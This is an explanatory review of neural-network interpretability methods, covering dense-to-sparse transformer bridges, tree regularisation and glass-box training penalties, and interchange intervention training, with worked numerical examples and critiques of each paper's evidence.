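Each bridge has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder multiplies the dense model's list of numbers by a learned matrix and keeps only the largest values. The result should match the sparse model's list at the same point. The decoder uses another learned matrix to convert the sparse model's list into the dense model's.

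A bridge is similar to a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that learns to represent a model's activations with a small number of active features and to reconstruct the activations from them. An ordinary sparse autoencoder can learn any features that reconstruct the activations well, but a bridge's features have to be the sparse model's own channels, which the sparse model calculates through its few readable connections.

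Training adds three penalties to the sparse model's usual one for mispredicting the next token. Let dᵢ be the dense model's list of activations just before block i, and sᵢ the sparse model's. Let encᵢ and decᵢ be the bridge's encoder and decoder at that point, and let y be the dense model's probabilities for the next token. The functions denseᵢ and sparseᵢ run the dense and sparse models, respectively, from block i to the end.

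The matching penalty compares the two lists in both directions:

L(match) = Σᵢ [ NMSE(encᵢ(dᵢ), sᵢ) + NMSE(decᵢ(sᵢ), dᵢ) ]

NMSE is the normalised mean squared error. Each bridge has to predict the sparse list from the dense one and vice versa.

The dense-to-sparse penalty runs the dense model up to block i, translates its list, and lets the sparse model finish:

L(dense→sparse) = Σᵢ KL(y ‖ sparseᵢ(encᵢ(dᵢ)))

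A large divergence means that the encoder lost information the sparse model needed, or that the later sparse blocks process the translated list differently from the dense blocks.

The sparse-to-dense penalty is the reverse, with the sparse model starting and the dense model finishing:

L(sparse→dense) = Σᵢ KL(y ‖ denseᵢ(decᵢ(sᵢ)))

The target is again the dense model's output. The dense model cannot adapt, so the early sparse blocks and the decoder have to produce a list that the dense blocks can use.

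The matching penalty alone would miss important details. Suppose the type of quotation mark accounts for 0.5% of the variation in the dense model's list. A bridge that reproduced everything else perfectly would have an error of only 0.005, but the hybrid would have no way to choose the right closing mark. The KL penalties would expose this problem on any text that contains strings.

Some experimental evidence also supports training on behavior as well as on activations. Because Korznikov and colleagues knew which neurons their sparse model used, they could check which tools recovered them. A sparse autoencoder, which only reconstructs a block's output, had a normalized error of 0.038, and its features had an average cosine similarity of 0.465 to the true ones (1 would be a perfect match). A transcoder, which has to imitate the block's computation by predicting its output from its input, did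 better, scoring 0.010 and 0.709. However, neither tool is a bridge, and the experiment covered only one block of a tiny model.

The hybrid runs also constrain when each model computes a result. Suppose the dense model identifies the type of quotation mark in block 2, but the sparse model doesn't do so until block 5. A run that switches from sparse to dense before block 4 would then give the dense model a list that lacks the answer its remaining blocks rely on. The easiest way to avoid the penalty is for the sparse model to compute the answer by the same point as the dense model. The runs put less constraint on how it does so inside a block, because bridges compare the models only between blocks.

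### How many mixtures the penalties cover

A model with 4 layers has 8 blocks, and each block could come from either model, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible mixtures. Gao and colleagues write that training would ideally cover all of them, but they use only the runs that switch models once, which they describe as a first-order approximation.

With 8 bridges and two directions, there are 16 hybrid runs. Two of them switch before the first block, so they take only their starting lists from one model and all 8 blocks from the other. The remaining 14 contain blocks from both models. There are 254 possible mixtures with blocks from both, so the penalties cover 5.5% of them. The other 240 switch at least twice, for instance from dense to sparse and back to dense. An 8-layer model, with 16 blocks, has 65,536 mixtures, and only 30 of them contain blocks from both models with a single switch.

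The approximation may be better than these percentages suggest, since two translations in a row should lose little if each loses almost nothing. But the errors could also add up. That would matter to a researcher who wants to replace a single block in the middle of the dense model, because doing so requires a mixture with two switches, which the penalties don't cover.

### Carrying an edit into the dense model

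Bridges let a researcher change one understandable number in the sparse model and make the corresponding change in the dense one. Say the sparse model has a channel for the type of quotation mark, which reads +2 at an opening double mark and −2 at an opening single mark. (These numbers, and the ones that follow, are invented.)

The researcher runs the sparse model on two versions of a prompt, one with single quotation marks and one with double, and subtracts the channel's value in the double version from its value in the single version. The difference is −4 at the opening mark and perhaps zero at every other token. The researcher then multiplies the channel's row in the decoder by this difference to get the change to make in the dense model. If the row starts 0.1, −0.3, 0, the first three dense channels change by −0.4, +1.2 and 0 at the opening mark.

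Finally, the researcher multiplies the change by a steering strength between 0 (no edit) and 1 (the full difference), adds it to the dense model's list of activations as it processes the double-quote prompt, and checks the model's next-token probabilities. Each block rescales its input before using it. The bridge was trained to translate activations from before this rescaling, but the edit is added after it, so Gao and colleagues multiply the decoder's numbers by the ratio between the two models' typical activation sizes.

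The subtraction works because the decoder is linear, so translating two lists and subtracting the results gives the same answer as translating the difference between the lists. But the decoder is trained only on complete lists from ordinary text, never on lists in which only one channel has been changed. Editing a single channel can therefore push the dense model into a state it would not reach on real text.

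### The two tests

Gao and colleagues tried this on one dense 4-layer model. They trained two sparse 4-layer models against it and used a different one for each test.

The quotation-mark test was more successful. The sparse model's circuit resembled the one described above, and the channel they edited was at the input to the last attention block. The prompt contained a string that opened with a double quotation mark. As they moved the channel towards its value for a single mark, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

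The other test used code in which a colon should follow "while True" and a new line should follow "return True". The sparse model has a channel at the input to the last MLP block that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", all of which should end in a colon. On a prompt ending in "return True", the team moved this channel towards its "while True" value. The dense model became more likely to print a colon, though the rise was less steep. They take this as a sign that the edit changed only part of what the dense model uses to determine how a line should end.

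Both edits came late in the 8-block model, with two blocks left after the quotation-mark edit and one after the colon edit. An edit that late could make a colon more likely by pushing the output directly towards it, without changing anything the dense model uses to recognise a "while" line. The quotation-mark result is harder to explain that way if the edit acts mainly at the opening mark, because the dense model's attention then has to carry the altered value to the end of the string. Neither test involved the first six bridges.

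The team wrote the puzzles and picked these two for the dense model. In each sparse circuit, they manually selected one channel that mattered when ablated and seemed to encode something they could name. Because these examples were hand-picked, the two successes show that an edit can carry over through a bridge, but not how often this would work for a typical channel.

A researcher could get a steering direction without any sparse model by running the dense model on both prompts and subtracting one set of activations from the other. A bridge is therefore worth building only if it provides something more, such as a readable circuit that shows where the quotation-mark signal comes from and which parts use it. The tests show that the edited channel affects the dense model, but not whether the rest of the sparse circuit has a counterpart there.

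The biggest gap is that Gao and colleagues do not report how much of the dense model's behavior the bridged sparse model accounts for. They could easily measure this with the hybrid runs. They could replace each dense block with its sparse counterpart in turn, then replace two blocks, three blocks and so on, and report how much the cross-entropy rises on ordinary code each time. A small rise would support treating the sparse model as a stand-in for the dense one, at least for its outputs. Without such a figure, readers cannot tell whether the sparse model closely matches the dense one or shares little with it beyond a few simple features.

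### Why it costs so much

A sparse model has to be about as capable as the dense model to stand in for all of it, so even with bridges, training it would take 100 to 1,000 times more computation. At those ratios, if the dense model cost $1 million to train, a matching sparse one would cost $100 million to $1 billion.

Current hardware makes it hard to save time by skipping multiplications by zero. Graphics chips are fast because they multiply large, regular tiles of numbers, but the nonzero weights in a sparse matrix are scattered irregularly. Gao and colleagues report that Nvidia's H100 chip can do about 989 trillion operations per second in its matrix units and about 60 trillion in the rest of the chip. Treating a matrix with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 as an ordinary matrix wastes 999 of every 1,000 multiplications, but handling it on the slower units gives up most of the chip's speed. The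 slower units finish sooner once fewer than about 1% of weights are nonzero. The team's training method can't yet take full advantage of this because it calculates full gradients and starts from a dense model.

Bridge training adds computation. With 8 blocks, computing every hybrid run at every step would mean running 8 blocks after the first bridge, 7 after the second and so on, for a total of 36 extra block runs in each model. The sparse model would do 44 block runs per step, compared with 8 in ordinary sparse training. With 16 blocks, it would do 152 instead of 16. A training program could reduce this by sampling a few bridges at each step, but it would check each one less often.

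Gao and colleagues expect some of the inefficiency to go away, since part of it comes from the many neurons in their sparse models that die during training. But they argue that even specialised chips could not make scattered weights as efficient as dense ones, because the chips need extra wiring to send each weight to the right place. They conclude that the method cannot fully interpret a frontier model, and suggest bridging one only on a narrow set of important tasks. In an online summary, Leo Gao said the main hope was a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps at the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model.

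### Later bridges, and methods that avoid a second model

Little public work has followed up on bridges. Drori's code adds bridge training and the circuit search to the kind of sparse training OpenAI released, and it ran about three times faster in his tests. But none of the experiments in his post uses a bridge.

One small bridged model is available on Hugging Face, a site where people share trained models. According to the page for *ss_bridges_d1024_f0.015625*, the sparse model has 2 layers and 1,024 channels, 1 in 64 of its weights is nonzero, and it trained on 3 billion tokens of simple stories. Its dense partner is one of Drori's. The partner's weights file, *ss_d128_f1 / pytorch_model.bin*, is 5.79 megabytes, or about 1.4 million weights if each takes 4 bytes. With only 4 blocks, there are 14 mixtures that contain blocks from both models, and the single-switch penalties cover 6 of them,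 a much larger share than in a 4-layer model. Testing how well mixtures with two or three switches work would therefore take little compute, but the page reports no results.

Other researchers have tried to make a dense model readable without training a second one. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) changes only attention, limiting how many earlier tokens each token can attend to. Its simplest example is a pair of small transformers that add two-digit numbers. Both give correct sums, but the ordinary one spreads its attention widely, while the sparse one attends to the two digits being added and then to the carried digit only when there is one.

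Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrite the dense model's own weights. They approximate a weight matrix W as the product of two sparse matrices, A and B:

W ≈ AB

The middle of this product is a new set of units, each reading from a few inputs and writing to a few outputs. A researcher can switch these units on and off to look for circuits, much as Gao and colleagues do with the parts of a sparse model. Because the product is fitted to reproduce the matrix's output on activations that the model actually produces, the fitting places its few nonzero entries where they matter most.

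The method takes few enough resources to try on much larger models than anyone has bridged. Yan and colleagues replaced single matrices in models up to Qwen3.5-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. In GPT-2 Small, a 12-layer language model from 2019, they replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices at once. Errors build up when so many approximations run in sequence, so they then adjusted the nonzero values to restore the model's predictions, keeping the pattern of connections fixed. The method matched the fidelity of competing replacements with less than 1% of the training data.

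They also report how much cross-entropy rises when the replacement is used instead of the original weights, a measurement that is missing for bridges. They compare circuits from different methods only when the replacements score within 0.001 of each other. It is less clear which approach is more readable. Each new unit has few connections, but these are to the dense model's existing channels, which can still mix unrelated meanings. A bridged sparse model has its own channels, and training pushes them towards simpler meanings, which is the main reason to train a second model.

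## How can a transparent model shape an opaque network's outputs during training?

Gao and colleagues left their dense model unchanged and trained the readable model to match it. In supervision, the readable model instead shapes the black box's training. The simplest form uses a penalty that depends only on the black box's outputs, so engineers can apply it to almost any network design.

Wu, Hughes and colleagues (2017) explain in *Beyond Sparsity* that a deep network usually has many weight settings that predict about equally well. If some of them are easier to explain than others, a penalty could steer training towards those, perhaps with little loss of accuracy.

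### Penalties for being hard to imitate

The early methods made the network easier for some glass box to copy, rather than training it to match a particular one. Tree regularisation, introduced by Wu and colleagues, fits a decision tree to the network's current yes-or-no predictions, as TREPAN does for a finished network. It then penalises the network for the average number of questions needed to get from the top of the tree to an answer, so of two equally accurate networks, the one with the shorter tree has the lower loss.

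Training adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the penalty, and fitting a tree does not provide that information. Wu and colleagues therefore trained a second, small network to estimate the tree's path length from the main network's weights, and used the slope of the estimate. They kept retraining the small network on recent weights because examples from early in training soon became irrelevant.

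One test of the tree penalty used 500 points in a square, split by a curved boundary, with a tenth of the labels near the boundary flipped. The tree penalty produced networks that predicted well and could be approximated by a short tree, while standard penalties on large weights failed to do both at any strength. On a speech task and on medical data about sepsis and HIV, the penalised networks were noticeably more accurate than decision trees trained directly on the data. A network can therefore be easy to approximate with a tree and still do better than one, though its advantage must come from cases where the tree and the network disagree.

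For some tasks, no single short decision tree can imitate an accurate network. *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization* (Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2019) instead uses a separate tree for each group of inputs that experts already treat differently, such as surgical and non-surgical patients in intensive care.

Plumb, Perer and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Black-box Models for Improved Interpretability*, designed a penalty for LIME's kind of explanation. Their method, ExpO, takes a training input, samples m slightly altered versions x₁ … xₘ, and fits the best linear model β to the network's outputs for them. The penalty is whatever the linear model misses:

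penalty = (1/m) Σⱼ (f(xⱼ) − β·xⱼ)²

The local linear model can have any coefficients β, so the network can make any prediction as long as it behaves almost linearly near each input. On seven regression datasets, the error of LIME's explanations on new data fell by 28% to 97%, and the networks predicted about as well as before or better. All the networks were small enough to train in a few minutes on a desktop processor.

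Plumb and colleagues also tested whether ExpO's explanations were more useful to people. They asked 60 online workers to raise a predicted house price to a target by changing one feature at a time, and dropped six whose results looked like random clicking. The rest needed 8.00 changes on average with the ExpO network and 11.45 with an ordinary one. When asked which explanations were more useful, 28 chose ExpO's, 11 chose the ordinary network's and 15 had no preference. The interface hid the features' names, so the study shows that the explanations predicted the network's behavior well, but not that people understood the network.

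### Matching a particular glass box

Acun and Nasraoui (2025), in *Pre-hoc and Co-hoc Explainability*, do give the network a specific model to match. In their "pre hoc" method, they train a glass box (they call it a white box) on the data and freeze it. They then train the black box on

L(pre hoc) = BCE(f) + λ₁ × JS(f, g) + λ₂ × Σθ²

BCE is cross-entropy for a yes-or-no outcome, and the last term is a standard penalty on the black box's weights θ. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each model's probabilities with the average of the two:

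JS(f, g) = ½ KL(f ‖ m) + ½ KL(g ‖ m), where m = ½(f + g)

It gives the same result if the models change places, and it never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69.

Suppose a borrower repaid, so the true label is 1, and the glass box gave repayment a probability of 0.6. The table shows the black box's loss at several probabilities with a penalty weight of 1, first using the simpler KL(f ‖ g) as the penalty and then JS. These losses leave out the term for large weights.

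| Black box's probability | Task loss | KL penalty | Total with KL | JS penalty | Total with JS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 | 0 | 0.511 |
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 0.092 | 0.315 | 0.024 | 0.247 |
| 0.90 | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.332 | 0.063 | 0.169 |
| 0.97 | 0.030 | 0.388 | 0.419 | 0.117 | 0.147 |

(Totals are rounded after adding.) With no penalty, the loss would keep falling as the probability approached 1. With the KL penalty, a probability of 0.8 gives a lower total loss than 0.9, and the minimum is at about 0.83. The penalty pulls the black box back toward the glass box's prediction even though the black box was closer to the truth.

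Pulling the network's prediction toward the transparent model's can sometimes improve it. If only 60% of similar borrowers repay, 0.6 is a better estimate of a borrower's chance of repaying than 0.97, and a network that outputs 0.97 has probably memorised the case.

JS pulls much less, and its total loss is lowest at about 0.97. But when Acun and Nasraoui write the loss out in full, their formula omits the average m and compares f and g directly. Applied to both outcomes, that version gives a penalty of 0.269 at a probability of 0.9, more than four times the JS penalty, so the same λ₁ would have quite different effects under the two formulas.

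The "co hoc" method trains both models at once, on a shared loss:

L(co hoc) = BCE(f) + BCE(g) + λ₁ × JS(f, g) + λ₂ × Σθ² + λ₃ × Σφ²

Here φ stands for the glass box's weights. Every update changes both models, so the glass box also moves towards the black box.

### What the penalty gained and cost

Acun and Nasraoui tested both methods on three public datasets. One, from the credit-scoring company FICO, has 10,459 applications for loans secured on a home, and the task is to predict whether the applicant will pay on time. The others contain 100,000 and 1 million film ratings, and the task is to predict whether a viewer gave a film at least 3. They measured accuracy by AUC and fidelity by the AUC between the two models' predictions.

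| Model | AUC, 100,000 ratings | Fidelity | AUC, 1 million ratings | Fidelity | AUC, credit | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glass box alone | 0.7655 | – | 0.7882 | – | 0.7616 | – |
| Black box alone | 0.7784 | 0.8287 | 0.8078 | 0.8875 | 0.7703 | 0.7728 |
| Black box, pre hoc | 0.7801 | 0.9094 | 0.8033 | 0.9404 | 0.7698 | 0.8454 |
| Black box, co hoc | 0.7816 | 0.9194 | 0.8036 | 0.9484 | 0.7743 | 0.8572 |

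Fidelity rose clearly on all three, and accuracy barely changed. The small accuracy gains are probably noise. In Acun and Nasraoui's earlier paper, *In-Training Explainability Frameworks*, a credit model trained with a λ₁ of only 0.01 scored 0.7591, which is 0.011 below the ordinary black box. A penalty that weak should change almost nothing, yet the drop is larger than the 0.004 gain from co hoc training on the same data.

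The earlier paper also gives results for each penalty weight, which show the cost better. On the million film ratings, the ordinary black box beats the glass box by 0.0196. This is what happens to that lead in pre hoc training:

| λ₁ | AUC | Fidelity | Share of the black box's lead that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.8076 | 0.9058 | 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.8033 | 0.9404 | 77% |
| 0.75 | 0.7954 | 0.9696 | 37% |
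| 1 | 0.7896 | 0.9856 | 7% |

Acun and Nasraoui describe accuracy as relatively stable across these settings, which is true of the AUC. But at λ₁ = 1 the black box loses almost all of its lead over the glass box, and using the glass box would be simpler. A weight of 0.25 seems like a good compromise here, though it raises fidelity only modestly, from 0.8875 to 0.9058.

The two models in these experiments were also easy to match. The glass box is a logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. The black box is a factorisation machine, which does the same and then adds a term for each pair of features, so it becomes a logistic regression if the pair terms shrink to zero. A deep network is much further from any linear model, and the experiments don't show how much accuracy it would lose to reach the same fidelity.

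Acun and Nasraoui report that co hoc training also made the glass box itself up to 3% more accurate, a benefit that may matter more in practice. A lender that has to use a readable model could train both models, deploy the glass box and discard the black box, much as Seo and Li do with SEE-Net.

### Agreement around a single case

The penalty described so far rewards agreement across the whole dataset, so the two models' predictions can still differ widely for a particular borrower. Acun and Nasraoui's 2025 paper adds a local version. During training, the Jensen–Shannon term for each example sums over its 10 nearest neighbors in the training data. To explain a prediction after training, the method finds the 100 nearest training examples and adjusts a copy of the glass box to match the black box on them. A feature's importance is its coefficient in that copy, multiplied by the feature's average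 distance from its mean.

The later step fits a surrogate, as LIME does, but it starts from a trained glass box and uses real cases instead of invented ones. On the credit data, the local glass box gave the same yes-or-no answer as the black box for about 96% of neighboring cases, against 66% for LIME. On the smaller film dataset, LIME scored 74%, while the local glass box scored 81% with no penalty during training and 99% with a λ₁ of 0.25. Most of the improvement on the film data came from changing the black box rather than explaining it better.

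The method is also faster than LIME, taking 0.011 seconds per explanation instead of 0.38, so the time saved makes up for the extra 5.1 seconds of training after 14 explanations. Acun and Nasraoui report more stable explanations than LIME's, but the stability score they give for LIME (0.2152 ± 0.0175) is identical to the score for one of their own method's settings, so one of the two is probably a copying error.

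### Correcting the glass box first

A training penalty based on a glass box can only teach the black box what the glass box already gets right. In *Intervening in Black Box*, Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2025) try to correct the glass box before training the black box on it. Their method, CBM-HNMU, works on image classifiers in four steps.

1. It finds the classes that the classifier most often confuses with one another, such as sword lilies and bougainvilleas.
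2. It fits a concept bottleneck model to the classifier's outputs for those classes. ChatGPT writes the list of concepts, such as "prominent spadix in the center of the flower". One tool picks out the image parts that a hidden layer responds to, and CLIP, a model that compares pictures with text, scores each part against each concept. The prediction is a weighted sum of the scores.
3. It finds the concepts that pushed images away from their true class or towards a wrong one, and sets their weights to zero.
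4. It retrains the classifier to match a combined set of probabilities. For the confused classes, these come from the corrected concept model, scaled so that the classes keep the same total probability. For all other classes, they are the classifier's own original probabilities.

Training one model on another's output probabilities is called distillation. Restricting it to a few classes matters here because the concept model is the weaker classifier overall. With one network design, a concept bottleneck model scored 54.5% on a set of bird photographs, while the black box scored 62.4%. Xiong and colleagues found that the method worked steadily when it covered fewer than a quarter of the classes and did much worse when it covered all of them.

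The experiments covered six classifier designs on three to five datasets each. Accuracy rose in all 24 comparisons, by about one percentage point on average. The largest gain was from 80.92% to 83.56% on CIFAR-10, and the smallest was 0.17 points.

It is less clear that the corrections caused the gains. In six of the comparisons, Xiong and colleagues also tested removing randomly chosen concepts. This raised accuracy by 0.30 points on average, compared with 0.72 for removing the harmful concepts, so about two fifths of the improvement didn't depend on which concepts they removed. The retraining also uses validation images that the classifier had not trained on, which could raise accuracy by itself.

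Two other results also suggest that some of the improvement may come from the extra training rather than the correction. On a dataset of flowers, three classifiers together corrected 144 test errors, 52 of which did not involve the confused classes. When Xiong and colleagues corrected the concept model for a small vision transformer on the same dataset, that model's accuracy rose only from 80.10% to 80.28%, while the transformer's rose from 97.24% to 98.20%. Retraining each classifier on the same images with an uncorrected concept model would separate the two effects. The random test does suggest that choosing the right concepts adds about 0.4 points.

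### What a mistaken glass box passes on

Now suppose the borrower repaid but the glass box gave repayment a probability of only 0.2. With the KL penalty and a weight of 1, the black box's loss is lowest when it gives repayment a probability of about 0.58, which is above one half, so its prediction is still correct. With a weight of 2, the loss is lowest at about 0.44, so the black box learns to predict that the borrower won't repay, even though the training data includes the true outcome.

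A simple glass box tends to make the same kind of error about a whole group. A linear credit model might give everyone in a poor postcode a lower score because it cannot represent what separates good borrowers from bad ones there. A black box could learn the difference, but the penalty for disagreeing with the glass box discourages it from doing so. Acun and Nasraoui warn in their earlier paper that their methods do not address unfairness in the black box and may make it worse.

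Training the models to agree also removes a useful warning. When two separately trained models disagree about an applicant, a loan officer has a reason to look at the case. After training with a strong penalty for disagreement, the models mostly agree, including where both are wrong. On the film data, the rise in fidelity from 0.8875 to 0.9856 would look like progress to an auditor, even though the black box had become less accurate.

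Xiong and colleagues limit these risks by training the black box on the concept model only for the confused classes, where they have tried to correct it. A concept with hidden information, like the "sports" label that also encoded gender, could still pass that information to the black box.

### Why the inside stays free

None of these penalties depends on how the black box reaches its output. For example, a logistic regression (the glass box) and a factorisation machine (the black box) might be trained on a bank's records in which every applicant who missed a payment was also pursued by a debt collector, and no other applicant was. The logistic regression adds 2 to the risk score for a missed payment. The factorisation machine adds 2 only when the record shows both a missed payment and a debt collector, through its term for the pair. Their outputs are identical on every record, so the penalty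 is zero.

Suppose an applicant missed one payment but never heard from a debt collector. The glass box adds 2 and the black box adds nothing, so the glass box is an inaccurate description of the black box here, just as the income tree was of the bank network that decided by region.

Sharing internal features doesn't solve the problem either. Su and colleagues' wrapper boxes use the language model's own features but reach their decisions differently.

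Training on outputs changes what happens inside the network. In one of Xiong and colleagues' examples, a network had mistaken a sword lily for a bougainvillea, partly because of the center of the flower. After retraining, it classified the image correctly, and the importance of that part fell from 0.11 to 0.05. But the loss would have been just as low if the network had fixed the mistake by relying on the background. Preventing that requires penalizing differences between the network's intermediate steps and those of the glass box. A logistic regression has no intermediate steps to match, because it computes a single weighted sum.

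## Can a network be trained to follow a known algorithm inside?

A program has intermediate steps for a network to match, unlike a logistic regression. For example, a program that adds three numbers as (a + b) + c first computes a + b, so a researcher can train a network to hold a + b in chosen neurons and use it as the program does. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2022) call this interchange intervention training in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They supervise the network with a causal model, which is a small program with named variables.

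The training method grew out of a test in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021), which swapped internal values in trained networks to check whether they followed a hypothesised program. The training method makes the same swaps while the network is learning and penalises it when the result is wrong.

### Swapping a value between two inputs

The method has four steps.

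1. The researcher writes the causal model. For the sum, it has one intermediate variable, S = a + b, and outputs S + c.
2. The researcher chooses the neurons that should hold S.
3. Both models process a base input, such as (1, 2, 3), and a source input, such as (4, 4, 0). The researcher then reruns the base input with the source's value of S in place of its own. In the program, S changes from 3 to 8, so the output is 8 + 3 = 11. In the network, the chosen neurons take the activations they had on (4, 4, 0).
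4. Training penalises the network if its output after the swap differs from 11.

The sum would have been 11 if a + b had been 8 and c had still been 3. The actual sums of the two inputs are 6 and 8.

Other networks could add every ordinary input correctly and still fail. If the chosen neurons held only a, the swap would give 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If they held b + c, it would give 1 + 4 = 5. If the rest of the network ignored them, the output would stay at 6. A penalty on ordinary outputs would be zero for all of these networks.

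The loss adds up the errors over pairs of inputs:

L = Σ Loss( C[S ← S(s)](b), N[H ← H(s)](b) )

Here b is the base input, s the source input, C the causal model, N the network and H the chosen neurons. C[S ← S(s)](b) is the causal model's output on b when the variable S is set to the value it takes on s. The other term is the network's output on b when H is set to the values it takes on s. The original experiments use cross-entropy as the loss. Training adjusts both the weights after the swap, which learn to treat the swapped-in value as the sum a + b, and the weights that produced that value on the source input.

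Geiger and colleagues prove that if this loss is zero for every pair, the causal model is a causal abstraction of the network, so changing S in the program always has the same effect as swapping the matching neurons. Checking every pair is rarely practical, so researchers use a sample. Three digits from 0 to 9, for example, give 1,000 inputs and a million ordered pairs.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

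Interchange intervention accuracy is the percentage of swaps after which the network and the causal model give the same output. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) notes that it equals ordinary accuracy when the base and the source are the same input, because swapping a value for itself changes nothing.

A tiny network in the 2022 paper shows how the two can differ. It computes "p and q", with 1 for true and 0 for false. One hidden neuron computes 0.45p + 0.05q and the other 0.05p + 0.5q, and the output is true if their sum is more than 1. The network is right on all four inputs, since the sum is 1.05 when p and q are both true and at most 0.55 otherwise.

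The causal model assigns p to the first neuron and q to the second. Suppose p is false and q is true in the base input, and the reverse in the source. Replacing the first neuron's value with its value from the source should give "true and true", so the output should be true. But the network computes only 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and outputs false. Each neuron depends slightly on the other's input, and the swap removes that contribution. Six of the 32 possible swaps fail, so interchange intervention accuracy is 81.25% although ordinary accuracy is 100%. A single training update fixed all six.

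*PLOT* (2026) notes that a high score supports the proposed match on the pairs tested but does not establish an exact one. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* (2026) adds that the measure compares only final outputs, so it does not account for the causal model's other variables. Interchange intervention training fixes in advance which neurons correspond to which variables. A researcher who searches for an assignment afterwards can find a match too easily, because sufficiently flexible maps can align almost any network with almost any algorithm.

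### The original experiments

Geiger and colleagues tried the method on three tasks. In the first, each input is a grid of four handwritten digits, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. A top-left digit of 0 to 3 selects the top right, 4 to 6 the bottom left, and 7 to 9 the bottom right. The causal model contains only this rule and takes the value of each digit as given, so the network still has to learn to read handwriting. The training images left out certain digits in certain positions, such as 1, 2 and 3 in the top right, and the test images included the missing combinations.

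| Training method | Test accuracy | Interchange intervention accuracy on test images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 20.60% |
| Ordinary, plus predicting each digit from its assigned neurons | 0.00% | 20.50% |
| Extra images made by swapping quarters of pictures | 90.90% | 92.00% |
| Interchange intervention training | 93.93% | 94.85% |
| Interchange intervention training, plus predicting each digit | 96.01% | 96.64% |
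| Interchange intervention training, without swaps between positions | 0.09% | 16.88% |

Every version scored above 99% on the training images. The successful versions also moved neuron values from one position to another, for example from the bottom left to the top right. This gave the network a 2 in the top right, a combination missing from the training images. Swapping quarters of pictures supplies the same missing combinations and did nearly as well, so most of the gain in accuracy probably came from training the network to treat the positions as interchangeable. Swapping internal values instead of pictures added about three points.

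In the second task, the network reads a command and a grid, then outputs the moves that take an agent to the right object. The causal model solves the whole task by working out the object's size, color and shape, finding it, and calculating the horizontal and vertical distances. The best version, which combined interchange intervention training with predicting the intermediate values, raised exact matches from 56% to 80% on new color combinations and from 42% to 75% on new size combinations. Exact matches rose only from 0% to 15% on new directions and from 6% to 26% on new lengths. So having a correct program for the whole task was not enough to make the network follow it in unfamiliar cases.

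The third task is to decide whether one sentence entails another, contradicts it or does neither, when the sentences combine words like "every", "some" and "not" in complicated ways. Geiger and colleagues had earlier found that BERT, a language model from 2018, got 88.5% right after ordinary training and partly followed a program based on logic. After interchange intervention training, its accuracy and interchange intervention accuracy were both close to 100%, provided that they assigned the program's variable to layer 6 or later. Training BERT on extra sentences also led to perfect answers, but its interchange intervention accuracy was very low. This is the clearest evidence in the paper that two networks can give the same answers while only one follows the program.

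### Parts of the network that nobody assigned

The original loss never swaps neurons that have no counterpart in the causal model, so those neurons can affect the output in unexpected ways. Suppose a network should compute 3x + 2, and the neuron assigned to that computation does so. Two spare neurons hold x and −x, and the network adds both to its output. Because they cancel, every answer is right and every swap of the assigned neuron gives the expected output. But if the base input is 4 and the source input is 1, swapping only the spare neuron that holds x changes the output from 14 to 11.

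Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *InterpBench*, fixed this with an additional "strictness" loss:

L(strict) = Σ Loss( y, N[U ← U(s)](b) )

U is a part of the network with no counterpart in the causal model, and y is the correct output for the base input. Replacing U's value with its value on another input should leave the answer unchanged. Another loss term trains the network on ordinary inputs. Parts outside the intended circuit often affected the output under the original method but rarely did under the stricter one.

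Gupta and colleagues used the method to make 86 small transformers with known circuits, for testing tools that search for circuits. For 85 of them, a tool called Tracr compiled a short program directly into the weights of another transformer, which served as the supervisor. Each network usually took one to eight hours to train on one graphics card. On this benchmark, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, was significantly better than subnetwork probing, which learns on/off switches for the parts. Earlier tests could not distinguish these two popular tools.

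When Gupta and colleagues replaced activations with their averages, only parts inside the known circuits mattered, but when they replaced activations with zeros, some parts outside mattered too. They say this could mean the circuits are not entirely accurate, though it also fits the common view that zeroing is an unreliable test. Their networks are very small, and each performs only one task.

The method often fails. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied it to 30 more programs. One did not compile in time, and 21 of the trained networks did not reproduce their program's behavior on new inputs. The other 8 did. The 21 networks failed even though the researchers had the exact program and a transformer that ran it in each case.

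### Training the explainer to match the network

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) reverses the roles by freezing the black box and training the explainer to match it under swaps. The black box classifies pictures with text, for example deciding whether a meme is offensive. A small language model, GPT-2, reads the classifier's internal representation and writes a sentence explaining the decision. Another component converts GPT-2's word scores back into a list of numbers, and a copy of the classifier's final layers predicts the decision from that list.

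The loss has four parts:

L = L(text) + L(output) + L(swap) + L(weights)

The text term trains GPT-2 on example explanations, which people wrote for two of the datasets and GPT-4o wrote for the memes. The output term is the KL divergence between the two predictions. The swap term is the KL divergence after making the same swap in the classifier's final layers and in the copy, with a random 20% of the neurons each time. The last term keeps the copy's weights close to the originals.

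To test the explainer, the team altered the classifier's internal representation until its decision changed, then checked whether the explainer's prediction changed in the same way. The score also depends on how often the explainer gave a usable prediction. Across four classifiers and three datasets, the full method beat a version with only the text and output terms in 10 of 12 cases and raised the average score from 43 to 55 out of 100. The full method adds both the swap term and the weight term, so this comparison does not show how much the swaps contributed.

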